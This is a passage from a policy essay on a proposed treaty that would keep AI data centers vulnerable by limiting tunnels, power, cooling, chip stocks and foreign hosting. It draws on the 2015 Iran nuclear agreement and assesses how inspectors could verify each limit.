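| 19,000 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 4 months | 11 months |

The calculation is crude because it ignores the time needed to rearrange the machines. Including that time would bring the last figure close to a year. But the calculation shows why the negotiators needed both limits. Cutting the centrifuges alone would have given 4 months, and cutting the stock alone 6 months, or 3 once Iran switched on its idle machines.

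The idle centrifuges were the purest hedging preparation on the list, since they produced nothing yet could double Iran's capacity. The agreement required Iran to remove about 13,000 of them, along with their pipework, and store them at its Natanz plant under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could withdraw them only to replace broken ones. Monitoring could detect a violation but not prevent one, so Iran could still have reinstalled the machines. About 1,000 of them were a newer model that did perhaps four times as much work as the older ones. Reinstalling just those would have cut the 11 months to about 6, not counting the months that reinstallation itself would have taken.

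Iran could also have built new centrifuges for a secret plant. To prevent this, the agreement covered two centrifuge parts: the *rotor tube*, the thin cylinder that spins, and the *bellows*, a flexible joint that some models need. Iran had to declare all its rotor tubes and bellows, along with the machines that made them, and the IAEA could number and count the parts for 20 years. Every centrifuge has at least one rotor, which takes special materials and precise work to make. By counting rotors, inspectors could limit the number of centrifuges in the country without knowing where a secret plant might be.

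Under an old IAEA rule, a state had to report a nuclear plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could finish the building first. Iran cited this rule in 2009, when Western governments exposed its plant at Fordow. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran returned to a stricter rule that requires notice as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors can check whether a site exists but not when the government decided to build it, so a state could still claim that it had only just decided.

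Iran could have pursued a bomb with uranium or with plutonium from a reactor it was building at Arak. It removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete, and nobody needed to watch for a quick reversal.

Nearly all these limits depended on a count, a weight or a laboratory measurement. Section T of the agreement's first annex instead banned work that could help to design a bomb, including computer models of nuclear explosions, and allowed certain explosive systems only if the other parties approved a non-nuclear use. These rules were hard to check because a computer model can be kept on a disk and the same detonators may be used in mining or in a bomb. In 2017 the head of the IAEA said that the agency had limited means of checking this section, while Russia argued that checking it was not the agency's job.

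### The end of the 2015 agreement

The limit on the number of centrifuges lasted 10 years, the limit on the uranium stock 15, and the limit on rotors 20. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years the breakout time could shrink almost to zero, because Iran would be running better centrifuges. The one-year breakout time was always temporary, which was one of critics' main objections.

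The Iran nuclear deal ended much sooner than planned. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, calling the deal too weak. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them one at a time, starting with the limit on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. A Pentagon official told Congress in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb, compared with about a year in 2018.

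The stock explains most of the change. Making a bomb's worth from 60 percent uranium takes only about 60 units of work. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have done that in about 5 days, plus setup time. Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium by June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations' sanctions that September, and Iran declared the agreement over in October. The old formula is now little use because the bombing wrecked the main enrichment plants and outsiders don't know how much equipment and uranium Iran can still use.

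Monitoring failed before the agreement formally ended. Iran stopped applying the extra inspection rules in February 2021, including early notice of new buildings, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras from the centrifuge workshops. The IAEA then said it no longer knew how many rotors and bellows Iran had made. Restoring the cameras later would not recover the missing months of records, so any new count would have to begin with whatever Iran chose to declare.

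## Writing the list of limited preparations

Drafters could allow every preparation, ban them all, or limit only some. The choice depends on how much warning time each limit would add and how much it would reduce protection and disrupt ordinary business.

### The case for limits and the case against

Limiting these preparations would preserve warning time. A state that needs 10 months to notice a breakout and another 4 to respond would act too late against a rival that already had a tunnel and power ready. It would therefore have little reason to leave its own compute unhardened.

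But protection also guards against countries outside the agreement. A deal between the United States and China would not bind Iran, whose drones hit three data centers in March 2026. Light protection would deal with much of this threat, because concrete roofs and a few interceptors can stop drones. A great power could still get through with heavy bombs and many missiles. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) describes a similar idea from the debate about abolishing nuclear weapons. The disarmament writer Jonathan Schell wanted to permit missile defenses strong enough to stop the small force a cheat could build in secret. An agreement on compute could likewise allow defenses against weak attackers and limit only those that would stop another signatory.

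Supporters of hardening can also appeal to the history of nuclear strategy. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009), an economist who helped found deterrence theory, recalled that the United States took about two decades to make its nuclear forces hard to destroy and get away from "soft, exposed, unready bombers and missiles". Exposed weapons tempt an enemy to strike first, so Cold War stability depended on protected weapons as well as on exposed cities. When Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they are in effect comparing data centers to cities, but a project that might produce decisive weapons looks more like a missile force.

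I think the comparison with missiles fails in one important respect, because a country that loses its data centers can still hit back with its missiles, whereas a country that loses its missiles cannot. The victim could destroy the attacker's data centers the same day, so neither side gains much by striking first. This holds only while both sides' data centers are exposed, which is a reason to limit hardening on both sides.

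Some people would reject the agreement whatever its terms. Delaney notes that the choice between mutual restraint and an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a delay, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who expects an American lead to be safe has good reason to want American compute protected underground.

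Limits would also affect the two countries differently. China has a working data center in the tunnels at Gui'an, and its government can move a project to the front of the queue for power, so it would lose more from limits on tunnels. It would also lose more from limits on stockpiles while American export controls last. The United States would lose more from limits on hosting. It has also promised to defend allies, and the historian Francis Gavin, on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), pointed to a tension between such promises and mutual vulnerability. A fair agreement would probably have to trade limits on tunnels for limits on hosting.

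### Whether equal hedges would steady an agreement

The two sides could keep equal preparations instead of limiting them. Nuclear strategists have debated this idea since 1946. That year the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed spreading dangerous plants evenly among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. The strategist Herman Kahn later argued that a country able to rearm quickly makes cheating unprofitable for others. Schell hoped that "factory would deter factory". Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, replied that only the products of factories deter, and that governments would constantly worry about falling behind in production speed.

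Schelling thought that rearmament capacity could not be abolished, and that the useful measure of it was how many weapons a government could build in a given time. He expected a "nervous world" in which former nuclear powers kept plans for rearming quickly and for attacking each other's facilities, so that any war could become a race to build the first few bombs. According to a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the incentive to rearm first would be much greater than in the Second World War, when few people understood what nuclear weapons could do. By contrast, Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that governments would weigh the costs before rearming, and that countries friendly enough to disarm would be less inclined to panic.

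Hedges have at least helped governments accept reductions. From 1994 the United States cut its deployed warheads while keeping others in reserve, and later administrations hoped to replace part of that reserve with the ability to build new warheads. Ford doubts that this ability would keep the peace after nuclear weapons were abolished, but thinks it is useful for reducing their number. In 2024 Ford added that some latency may even be stabilizing, because Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons might restrain China.

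Two countries that rearm with nuclear weapons can deter each other again, but if two countries harden their compute, neither can stop the other's AI project by force, and the race resumes. A threat to build a tunnel if the other country builds one therefore works only if both would rather leave their compute exposed than race with it underground.

The timing also matters. Suppose State A secretly begins a breakout, and State B notices after 10 months and begins its own the same day.

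| A's breakout time | B's breakout time | Time B has to act before A is protected | Time B is exposed to a protected A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 2 months | 22 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 14 months | None |

Each side shortens its own period of exposure by hedging, whatever the other has done. But if both hedge, each has only 2 of the 4 months it needs to act. Equal hedges therefore destabilize the agreement unless detection takes much less than 10 months, and neither side can safely give them up alone, which is the best argument for limiting them by treaty.

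### Breakout times with reported durations

The original example assumed that getting power would take 36 months. It might take only 12 for a government that gives its own site priority, or 60 for a company waiting for a gas turbine. The table keeps the example's other durations, including 30 months for the tunnel and 12 for the finishing steps.

| Ready in advance | Power takes 12 months | Power takes 36 months | Power takes 60 months |
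|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 months | 48 months | 72 months |
| Tunnel | 24 months | 48 months | 72 months |
| Power | 42 months | 42 months | 42 months |
| Tunnel and power | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

A limit on advance power alone would not slow a government in a hurry, which is the kind of state a rival should worry about. Such a government saves time by having a spare tunnel, and arranging power in advance saves it none. The reverse is true for a company waiting in a queue for power.

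Keeping the two apart means the underground route takes 24 months or more in every column, which is at least as long as hosting abroad takes without preparation.

The formula's 24 months depend on crews installing cooling and racks after the power arrives. If they could install these while waiting for power, a government with a tunnel and quick access to power would need 12 months for power and 3 to move the chips, or 15 in all. That is only a month more than a rival needs to notice and respond.

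### Scoring the preparations

The ranges below come from the three power durations in the previous table. Undoing a preparation means removing it so that the owner can't quickly get it back.

| Preparation | Months saved alone | Months saved if the rest of its route is ready | Civil value | Visibility | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty tunnel | 0 to 18 | 30 | Medium | High during digging, then low | Low |
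| Spare power nearby | 0 to 30 | 12 to 60 | High | High | Medium |
| Cooling and racks in rock | None without a tunnel | 9 | Low | High | High |
| Chips stored at the tunnel | 2 | 2 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Hosting terms on paper | 6 | 6 | High | Low | Low |
| Finished hall abroad | 12 | 12 | High | High | Medium |

Adding these scores into one total would be misleading, because the tunnel and the power supply each lose most of their value without the other. Judging by the table, large cooling systems under rock seem like a good place to start, because they have few civilian users and their outdoor equipment is easy to see. A private hosting promise is among the worst candidates, since a host could cancel it and repeat it by telephone the next day.

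### Five forms of limit

A *ban* is the simplest limit and suits equipment with little civil use, such as cooling for a hundred thousand chips under a mountain. A ban on all spare tunnels or generators would stop too much ordinary business.

A *numerical cap* allows ordinary use up to a set amount. States tend to build up to a cap, as Japan did with its submarine tenders, so the cap has to be safe even if every state reaches it. Caps suit chips because inspectors can count them.

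*Advance notice* doesn't prevent any work, but it can save a rival much of the 10 months it would otherwise need to detect that work. It also makes violations easier to prove, because if every large excavation requires notice, an unannounced one is a breach whatever its purpose.

*Required separation* lets a state keep two useful things, but not in the same place. Schelling objected to proposals to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could then disable the force by hitting the warheads, the missiles or the road between them. In a vulnerability agreement, that weakness is useful. A rival that sees crews building a power line to a tunnel can threaten the line, which is a smaller step than bombing a working data center. Schelling also worried that a crisis could start a race to bring the parts together, and that worry applies here too.

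*Required exposure* requires the compute itself to meet a condition, such as standing above ground at declared sites. The requirement covers even methods of protection that the drafters never thought of. But a state can comply fully until the day it breaks out, so the requirement adds no warning time unless other limits slow the preparations.

### The separation rule

Since a spare tunnel and a spare power supply are of little use without each other, the rule can measure each site by whichever it has less of. The Torus units used in the Gui'an estimate allow about 3.6 chips per square meter of floor, with two-thirds of the floor left for other equipment, and about 480 chips per megawatt:

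*protected capacity in chips = the smaller of (3.6 × protected floor in m²) and (480 × available power in MW)*

If the limit were 10,000 chips per site, an owner could have any amount of protected floor with up to about 21 megawatts of power, or any amount of power with up to about 2,800 square meters of protected floor. An empty limestone mine with a small power supply for construction would easily comply, as would a large power plant beside a small bunker. The records archive with a 250-megawatt substation would exceed the limit if it had 10,000 square meters of protected floor, because it would have capacity for 36,000 chips. Its owner could comply by removing most of the transformers.

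The formula should include only the inputs that take longest, so it leaves out cooling. If it counted cooling, a site with a large tunnel and ample power would count as having zero capacity until its coolers arrived, and by then the state would have almost finished preparing.

"Available power" has to include any supply that crews could connect during the 9 months of installing cooling and racks. At 2 kilometers of line a month, they would build 18 kilometers in that time, so a radius of 20 kilometers is a reasonable start. A government could build faster by putting several crews on the route at once, so the rule should also count any large transformer installed or stored within the radius, even if no line reaches it yet.

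### Purpose and physical features

Ford's 2010 paper distinguishes countries that keep the ability to build nuclear weapons as a deliberate policy from those that have it as a by-product of a power industry. The distinction matters to strategists because a government with a plan can probably move faster, but it is a poor basis for a treaty rule. A mine operator and a defense ministry may own identical caverns, and the ministry could avoid a rule based on ownership by leasing its cavern from the mine operator.

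Leaders may also prefer not to find a violation. Ford cites a warning by the weapons inspector David Kay that governments sometimes twist verification to avoid conclusions that would force them to act. Kay's examples include Allied inspectors who ignored German rearmament between the world wars. Such leaders can explain away a violation more easily if the rule depends on purpose than if it limits a measured floor area.

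Physical tests catch some innocent owners. The records archive, for example, may have inherited its substation from a closed factory. Exemptions can help, but an exemption that depends on purpose brings back the problem of judging purpose, as happened with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, so each exemption needs its own physical condition.

### A sample list

Every number in this first draft is illustrative. "Protected floor" means floor space beneath more than 5 meters of rock, earth or concrete, so ordinary blast walls and anti-drone roofs don't count.

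1. **Exposed compute.** Each party keeps at least 90 percent of its AI chips above ground at declared sites.
2. **Protected sites.** No site has a protected capacity above 10,000 chips.
3. **Cooling.** No protected site has more than 20 megawatts of cooling, and its coolers and main transformers stand in the open.
4. **Digging.** A party gives 6 months' notice before digging more than 2,800 square meters of protected floor.
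5. **Stocks.** Uninstalled AI chips stay below 15 percent of those installed, and their owners keep them at exposed sites.
6. **Hosting.** A party's companies run no more than 100,000 AI chips in any one foreign country.
7. **Exemptions.** Civil-defense shelters, working mines and transport tunnels don't count, and existing sites may keep their declared size.
8. **Response.** If one party breaks a limit, the other may suspend the same limit.
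9. **Review.** The parties revise the numbers every year.

The eighth entry follows a suggestion from the literature on nuclear disarmament. In a 2012 paper for Brookings, Michael O'Hanlon argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation. Without such rules, a state that rearmed in response to a violation would itself be violating the treaty.

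### Ways around the list

**Exposed compute.** Under a 10% limit, a country with 4 million AI chips could put 400,000 of them wherever it liked, enough for four of the largest training clusters. A fixed limit of, say, 100,000 chips outside large declared sites would prevent this. It would also limit dispersal within the country, but it would burden universities and small firms, which might together own more than 100,000 chips. Exempting small owners would ease that burden but would again let a country keep many more chips outside the declared sites.

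A state could also build its declared sites in the middle of cities, where an attack would kill thousands of people. The prospect of those deaths would discourage an attack even if the sites were not hardened. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend remote locations to keep cities from being harmed in an attack, and the list could require new large sites to be built in such places.

**Protected sites.** Delaney describes how a state might enlarge its compute in steps too small to provoke a response. Under a per-site limit alone, it could protect 198,000 chips by building twenty sites of 9,900 chips each. A national limit of 30,000 protected chips would prevent that.

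It could instead leave a large tunnel without power and truck in diesel generators later. Fuel is the weak point of this plan, because running 21 megawatts for 90 days takes about 11 million liters. The rule should therefore count gas pipelines and large fuel depots within the radius as available power. Tanker deliveries could still keep the hall running for a few weeks. The definition of breakout could exclude that by requiring 90 days of continuous operation, but a rival might consider the chips dangerous long before then.

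**Cooling.** A hall beside a river or reservoir needs no visible coolers, so the limit should also cover water. Removing 20 megawatts of heat takes about half a cubic meter of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C, and the limit would allow a protected site pipes for no more than that. Pumped-storage plants move far more water to make electricity, so the rule would instead bar them from adding protected floor space beyond what their turbines need.

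**Digging.** Crews could dig several chambers of 2,700 square meters and join them later. Drafters can prevent this by counting all new floor area within 5 kilometers as one total. A harder problem is that a large mining country might send thousands of honest notices, making a dishonest one easy to miss. Requiring notice only for digging within 20 kilometers of a large power supply would reduce the number of notices, but it would still be high near cities.

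**Stocks.** An owner could get around a limit on finished chips by storing dies and memory instead, or by leaving finished chips with a friendly distributor. The list should count dies and memory stacks separately and attribute everything on a party's territory to that party, whoever owns it. It should also allow manufacturers their ordinary work in progress.

**Hosting.** This entry needs a worldwide total as well as a limit per country, because American companies could otherwise run 100,000 chips in each of five countries. The total would restrict the United States heavily, since the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus alone could hold 480,000 chips, at 480 per megawatt. If the host country puts the chips under rock, they should also count toward the limit on protected capacity for the owner's country.

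A party could get around the rule more effectively by using host-owned companies. A Gulf company, for example, could buy the chips itself and privately promise them to Washington. Counting every large site that a party's companies supply, rent or operate would cover many of these arrangements, but not a promise between governments about machines that neither side's companies are involved with. The only real remedy I can see is for the main host countries to join the agreement.

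A state could abuse the exemptions for shelters and transport tunnels by calling a large powered cavern a shelter, or by closing a subway line and filling it with racks. A shelter should therefore lose its exemption if it has more than 2 megawatts of power, and a transport tunnel should lose its exemption when the traffic stops, which would be easy to notice on a busy subway line.

The exemption for existing sites would reward whoever dug fastest before signing. The parties could prevent this by setting the cutoff date before negotiations began. Tencent's tunnels at Gui'an, with cooling for roughly 12,000 modern chips, would exceed the site limit. Tencent could keep them but not add power or cooling.

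**Response.** A state that wanted to break out could accuse its rival of a violation and use this entry as a pretext. To limit the damage, the response should match the breach in size. If one party exceeds its national total by 10,000 chips, the other may exceed its own by up to 10,000.

**Review.** Some limits would go out of date quickly. If the power density of AI servers rises fourfold by 2027, as the International Energy Agency expects, and chips per megawatt stay the same, 2,800 square meters will hold 40,000 chips instead of 10,000. A party that benefits from an outdated limit can refuse to revise it, so the list could provide that the limits tighten automatically unless both parties agree otherwise.

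Better algorithms make this much harder. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the limit on the national total would have to fall from 30,000 chips to 10,000 after one year, 3,300 after two and 1,100 after three just to remain as strict as it was at the start. By then it would affect banks and hospitals that keep a few machines in a vault. Drafters who want to limit a dangerous ability should therefore set these numbers to expire after two or three years. If they only want to stop either side from gaining a lead, they can tie the limit to the size of the largest current projects, which could let it last longer.

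## Verifying the limits

Inspectors would check the sample list by measuring floor area, power supply and cooling, often at sites that contain no AI chips. This is closer to traditional arms control than most proposals for AI treaties are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that AI systems offer nothing equivalent. Inspectors can read an electrical transformer's rating from its nameplate, although they have to find the transformer first.

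### What the AI verification studies cover

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of that year's studies, describes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The study concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for months. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

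All three technical layers monitor chips, so they would not detect an empty tunnel. The methods that would, such as satellite images, checks of building designs, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, are among 15 that Baker and colleagues class as supplements because each is narrow or easy to evade. That ranking makes sense for a hidden computer cluster, which can look like any warehouse. But a new tunnel or a 200-megawatt substation is harder to disguise, so some of the supplements would become the main checks in a vulnerability agreement.

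Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon states could use each method in their catalog. They rate chip registries, satellite images, financial intelligence and human sources as highly feasible, with less than a year needed to set them up. Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center would take up to two years, and tamper-proof devices that supervise chips would take two to five. The methods that suit tunnels are therefore mostly those states could use soonest. But the estimates assume political will like that of the United States after September 11, and Scher and Thiergart have "low confidence" in most of them. A high rating means only that states know how to use a method, and the method could still miss careful cheating.

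Both studies address how to check the ways states develop or use AI. To check how ready a state is to harden its AI compute, inspectors would have to record floor area and power capacity instead of computing operations, before any chips arrived. They would also need access to mines, shelters and substations whose owners have nothing to do with AI.

### The baseline declaration

Each party would start by declaring its protected floor space, the power and cooling near it, its AI chips and its compute abroad. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. One tool is the itemized list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI version would list a data center's chips, memory, network equipment and cooling, and would stay confidential. Krawec rates it as hard to introduce because no international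 body can demand it, but a treaty could create such a body. For a vulnerability agreement, the list would also have to include empty rooms.

A declaration is not evidence of what a party has left out, but it makes any omission a violation. Krawec explains that the IAEA's confidence comes from comparing declarations with inspections and outside information. Old satellite images would help because, if an undeclared tunnel were discovered, the parties could use them to find out when the digging began.

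Chips would be the least reliable part of the baseline. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but the facilities it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more tracing, which is more than thirty times the national limit of 30,000 protected chips suggested earlier.

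### Design information before construction

The IAEA checks a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. Inspectors should examine a tunnel before its concrete lining covers any side passages and cable ducts.

Plans would also make the spoil heap much more informative. At Pickaxe Mountain, analysts could not tell the shape of the space the rock had come from. If a party declares a hall of 2,800 square meters with a 6-meter ceiling, its crews should remove 16,800 cubic meters of solid rock. Assuming rock takes up 50% more space once broken, that is about 25,000 cubic meters, or 1,700 truckloads of 15 cubic meters each. If a camera at the entrance records 3,400 loads, the crews have probably dug a second hall.

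An inspector could therefore be highly confident about the size of a declared tunnel. Substation plans are also useful because they show spaces left for more transformers. Design information does not help with stored chips, and it helps with hosting only if the host country shares its plans. A party might also give notice late, but inspectors could prove this more easily than under Iran's 2015 agreement, because the sample list counts back from the start of digging, which satellites can date.

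### Routine visits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. An empty tunnel is easy to monitor between visits because nobody has much reason to go in, whereas staff come and go all day in a working data center. A seal on the door and a camera might be enough for the tunnel.

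Annual inspections could miss the installation of cooling and racks entirely, because crews in the worked example need only 9 months to do it. If inspectors visited every 3 months and took a month to analyze their findings, they would detect the work within 4 months instead of the 10 assumed earlier. A rival that needed another 4 months to respond would be ready 4 months before the end of a 12-month breakout. Visiting 200 sites four times a year would take eight teams, each making two visits a week. These visits would speed up detection only at declared sites.

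Inspectors could be fairly sure of the power supply after reading nameplates and walking the lines, and a meter could cover the time between visits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, separate from the chips, that can detect training hidden in a load declared as inference. Training repeats the same cycle of computation, and the meter detects that rhythm in the power draw. It still worked against many kinds of disguise, but did worse when the operator varied the amount of real work in each cycle. At a site like Tencent's tunnels, such a meter could reveal that AI training had replaced ordinary computing. New transformers and coolers would give an earlier warning, because the meter can detect training only after the chips are running.

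For compute abroad, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. A party could offer these if the host country refused to admit inspectors. The method is relatively well established and can confirm that declared chips are where they should be, but it would be less reliable for finding a data hall that the operator wanted to hide.

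### Remote sensing

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Their evidence is a single study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main clue, because a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A data center a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket, and one a hundredth as powerful fits in a 12-meter container.

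The sample list's limit of 20 megawatts of cooling is above this threshold, so a site that exceeded the limit should be visible if its coolers stood in the open. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A classifier trained to find working data centers would also miss the preparations, since an empty tunnel has no coolers yet.

Satellite images can clearly show digging, as they did in Iran, but reveal little about a finished tunnel. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already use other sensors to detect underground construction, though these may not distinguish a data hall from any other cavern. Analysts could also look for unexplained loads on the power grid, but a state might avoid the grid altogether, for example by using naval reactors. The US Navy has at least 100, and each can generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts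 of electricity.

A state could also put its chips under the sea, so the sample list's definition of protected floor would have to include space under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods. Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat from pods at about 35 meters, the depth of today's underwater data centers. Repairs would be a serious problem because a large training run needs constant attention. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 chips.

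Teague and colleagues consider underground halls and disguised industrial buildings more likely ways to cheat than underwater projects. An underwater project is easiest to catch during construction, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can follow them. Monitors would miss this chance if a state laid its cables before monitoring began. They would also miss the construction of any tunnels dug before then, so old tunnels need particular attention in the baseline.

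### Supplier and financial records

Manufacturers' records show who bought each large transformer and where it went. Inspectors could compare serial numbers at a substation with those records and ask about any transformer they could not find. A government that controlled both the manufacturer and the buyer could alter their records, though Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs make forgery harder.

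Financial records could give an auditor moderate confidence about large purchases of chips and hosting, but little about tunnel digging. An auditor could hardly miss the $6.7 billion needed to fill the Gui'an tunnels with AI chips. But the $225 million for digging them, spread over 30 months, comes to $90 million a year, which a great power could easily hide in its construction budget.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

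Workers who dig a tunnel can tell inspectors how big it is and whether it has a second chamber, even if they don't know what it is for. That is enough, because the limits are physical. Baker and colleagues recommend regular meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They were writing about AI developers, whose papers on three well-known models each credit between 287 and 1,254 contributors. A vulnerability agreement would have to extend these programs to tunnel crews, utility engineers and truck drivers, many of whom leave when the job ends.

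The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others:

*chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.995^(number of people who know)*

The chance that someone would report a secret cavern known to 500 people is 92 percent, compared with 3 percent for a private hosting promise known to six officials. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. Inspectors could still have moderate confidence that someone would report a large construction project, but very little confidence that anyone would report a promise or a small store of chips.

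### Inspections of suspect sites

A challenge inspection lets one party demand entry to a site it suspects, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections, but a state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. That delay would matter little for a tunnel, because nobody can fill in a large hall or quietly remove several 200-ton transformers in four and a half days. But a state could remove chips in that time, since 10,000 of them would fit on about 21 trucks.

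In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished, empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that it was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor but could, with substantial changes, house a plant to extract plutonium. The visit did not reveal what North Korea intended to do with the site, but if the two countries had agreed on limits for floor area and power, the team could have checked whether the site complied.

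### False alarms

Before inspectors can visit a suspect site, someone has to choose it. Suppose that a country has 200 underground projects, and 2 of them are hedges that break the limits. A remote method flags 90 percent of hedges and 10 percent of the rest:

*hedges flagged = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8*

*innocent projects flagged = 198 × 0.1 = 19.8*

The method flags about 22 projects, of which about 2 are violations. It correctly classifies nine out of ten projects of each kind, violating and innocent, but innocent projects are so much more common that a government that treated every flag as a violation would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

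A second, equally accurate check of only the flagged projects would remove most of the false alarms. The table shows the average results if the checks are independent.

| Checks a project must fail | Hedges flagged | Innocent projects flagged | Share of flags that are real | Chance of missing at least one hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% | 19% |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% | 34% |
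| Three | 1.5 | 0.2 | 88% | 47% |

Each added check makes an accusation more reliable but also gives a hedge another chance to go undetected. The best response to a single flag is therefore to ask for an explanation or an inspection, and a more serious response should wait for further evidence. Two teams could complete twenty-two week-long inspections in eleven weeks, which is manageable.

The gain also depends on the checks being independent. If a satellite photograph and the utility's records both show a large substation, both may be showing a connection left by a closed factory. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the 19.8 false alarms, only about 14 percent of the remaining flags would be real. A utility record combined with a worker's account of the tunnel's size would be better evidence, because the two are prone to different errors.

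### Secrets and targeting data

Inspectors who enter bunkers will sometimes come across command posts or weapons stores, and their notes on a company's power system could help a saboteur. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty carries a risk of leaks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival could use declarations to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that states could reduce the risk through "deterrence and shielding".

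A vulnerability agreement limits the shielding of data centers. This is acceptable between the parties for exposed data centers, because each has agreed that the other can target them. But inspection data could leak to countries outside the agreement, and an inspection could reveal the weak points of bunkers that have nothing to do with AI.

Inspectors could avoid many of these secrets by checking a bunker's power lines, cooling and fuel deliveries from outside. This could work because, under the separation rule, a bunker with less than about 21 megawatts of power complies whatever is inside. But inspectors might miss a reactor or a large fuel store that the owner had installed underground.

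For sites that inspectors do have to enter, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows *managed access*. The host may cover sensitive equipment and papers, and may limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. This protects secrets but leaves inspectors less certain of what the site contains. If 5 of a site's 50 rooms contain AI racks and inspectors may open 10, they have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one room contains racks, the chance is 20 percent.

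Instruments can also be used to check one fact without revealing anything else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons outside the closed canister, because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could similarly make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets. For a tunnel, a scanner could measure the floor and show only whether it was over the limit. Both sides would have to examine the scanner closely enough to trust it, and developing one would take time and money.

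The parties could also use inspectors from a third country or an international agency, who would have less reason to pass secrets to a rival. Baker and colleagues warn that such a body may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Finally, each party could keep a few military sites closed to inspectors. This would be the simplest remedy but also the most dangerous, because one closed site the size of Tencent's tunnels could hold a whole training cluster. The parties should allow closed sites only where inspectors can confirm from outside that the power supply is small.

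### Confidence in each limit

The ratings describe an inspector's chance of detecting a violation large enough to matter before the breakout is complete. They assume quarterly visits, satellite monitoring and a right to inspect suspect sites.

| Limit | Confidence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of AI chips exposed at declared sites | Low | Inspectors can count declared chips, but 22% of the world's frontier chips have no traced owner, which is more than the 10% allowance. |
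| Capacity of protected sites | Moderate | Floor and power are easy to measure at declared sites. Old tunnels and power sources inside the rock are harder to find. |
| Cooling at protected sites | High | Large coolers must stand in the open, and inspectors can measure water pipes. Seabed sites need separate monitoring. |
| Notice before digging | High | Satellites show new excavation, and many workers know about it. Extensions dug from inside an existing tunnel are harder to detect. |
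| Stocks of uninstalled chips | Low | Boxed chips use no power, few people need to know about them, and trucks can move them before an inspection. |
| AI chips run by a party's companies abroad | Moderate | Large sites are visible and expensive, but the host may refuse entry. |
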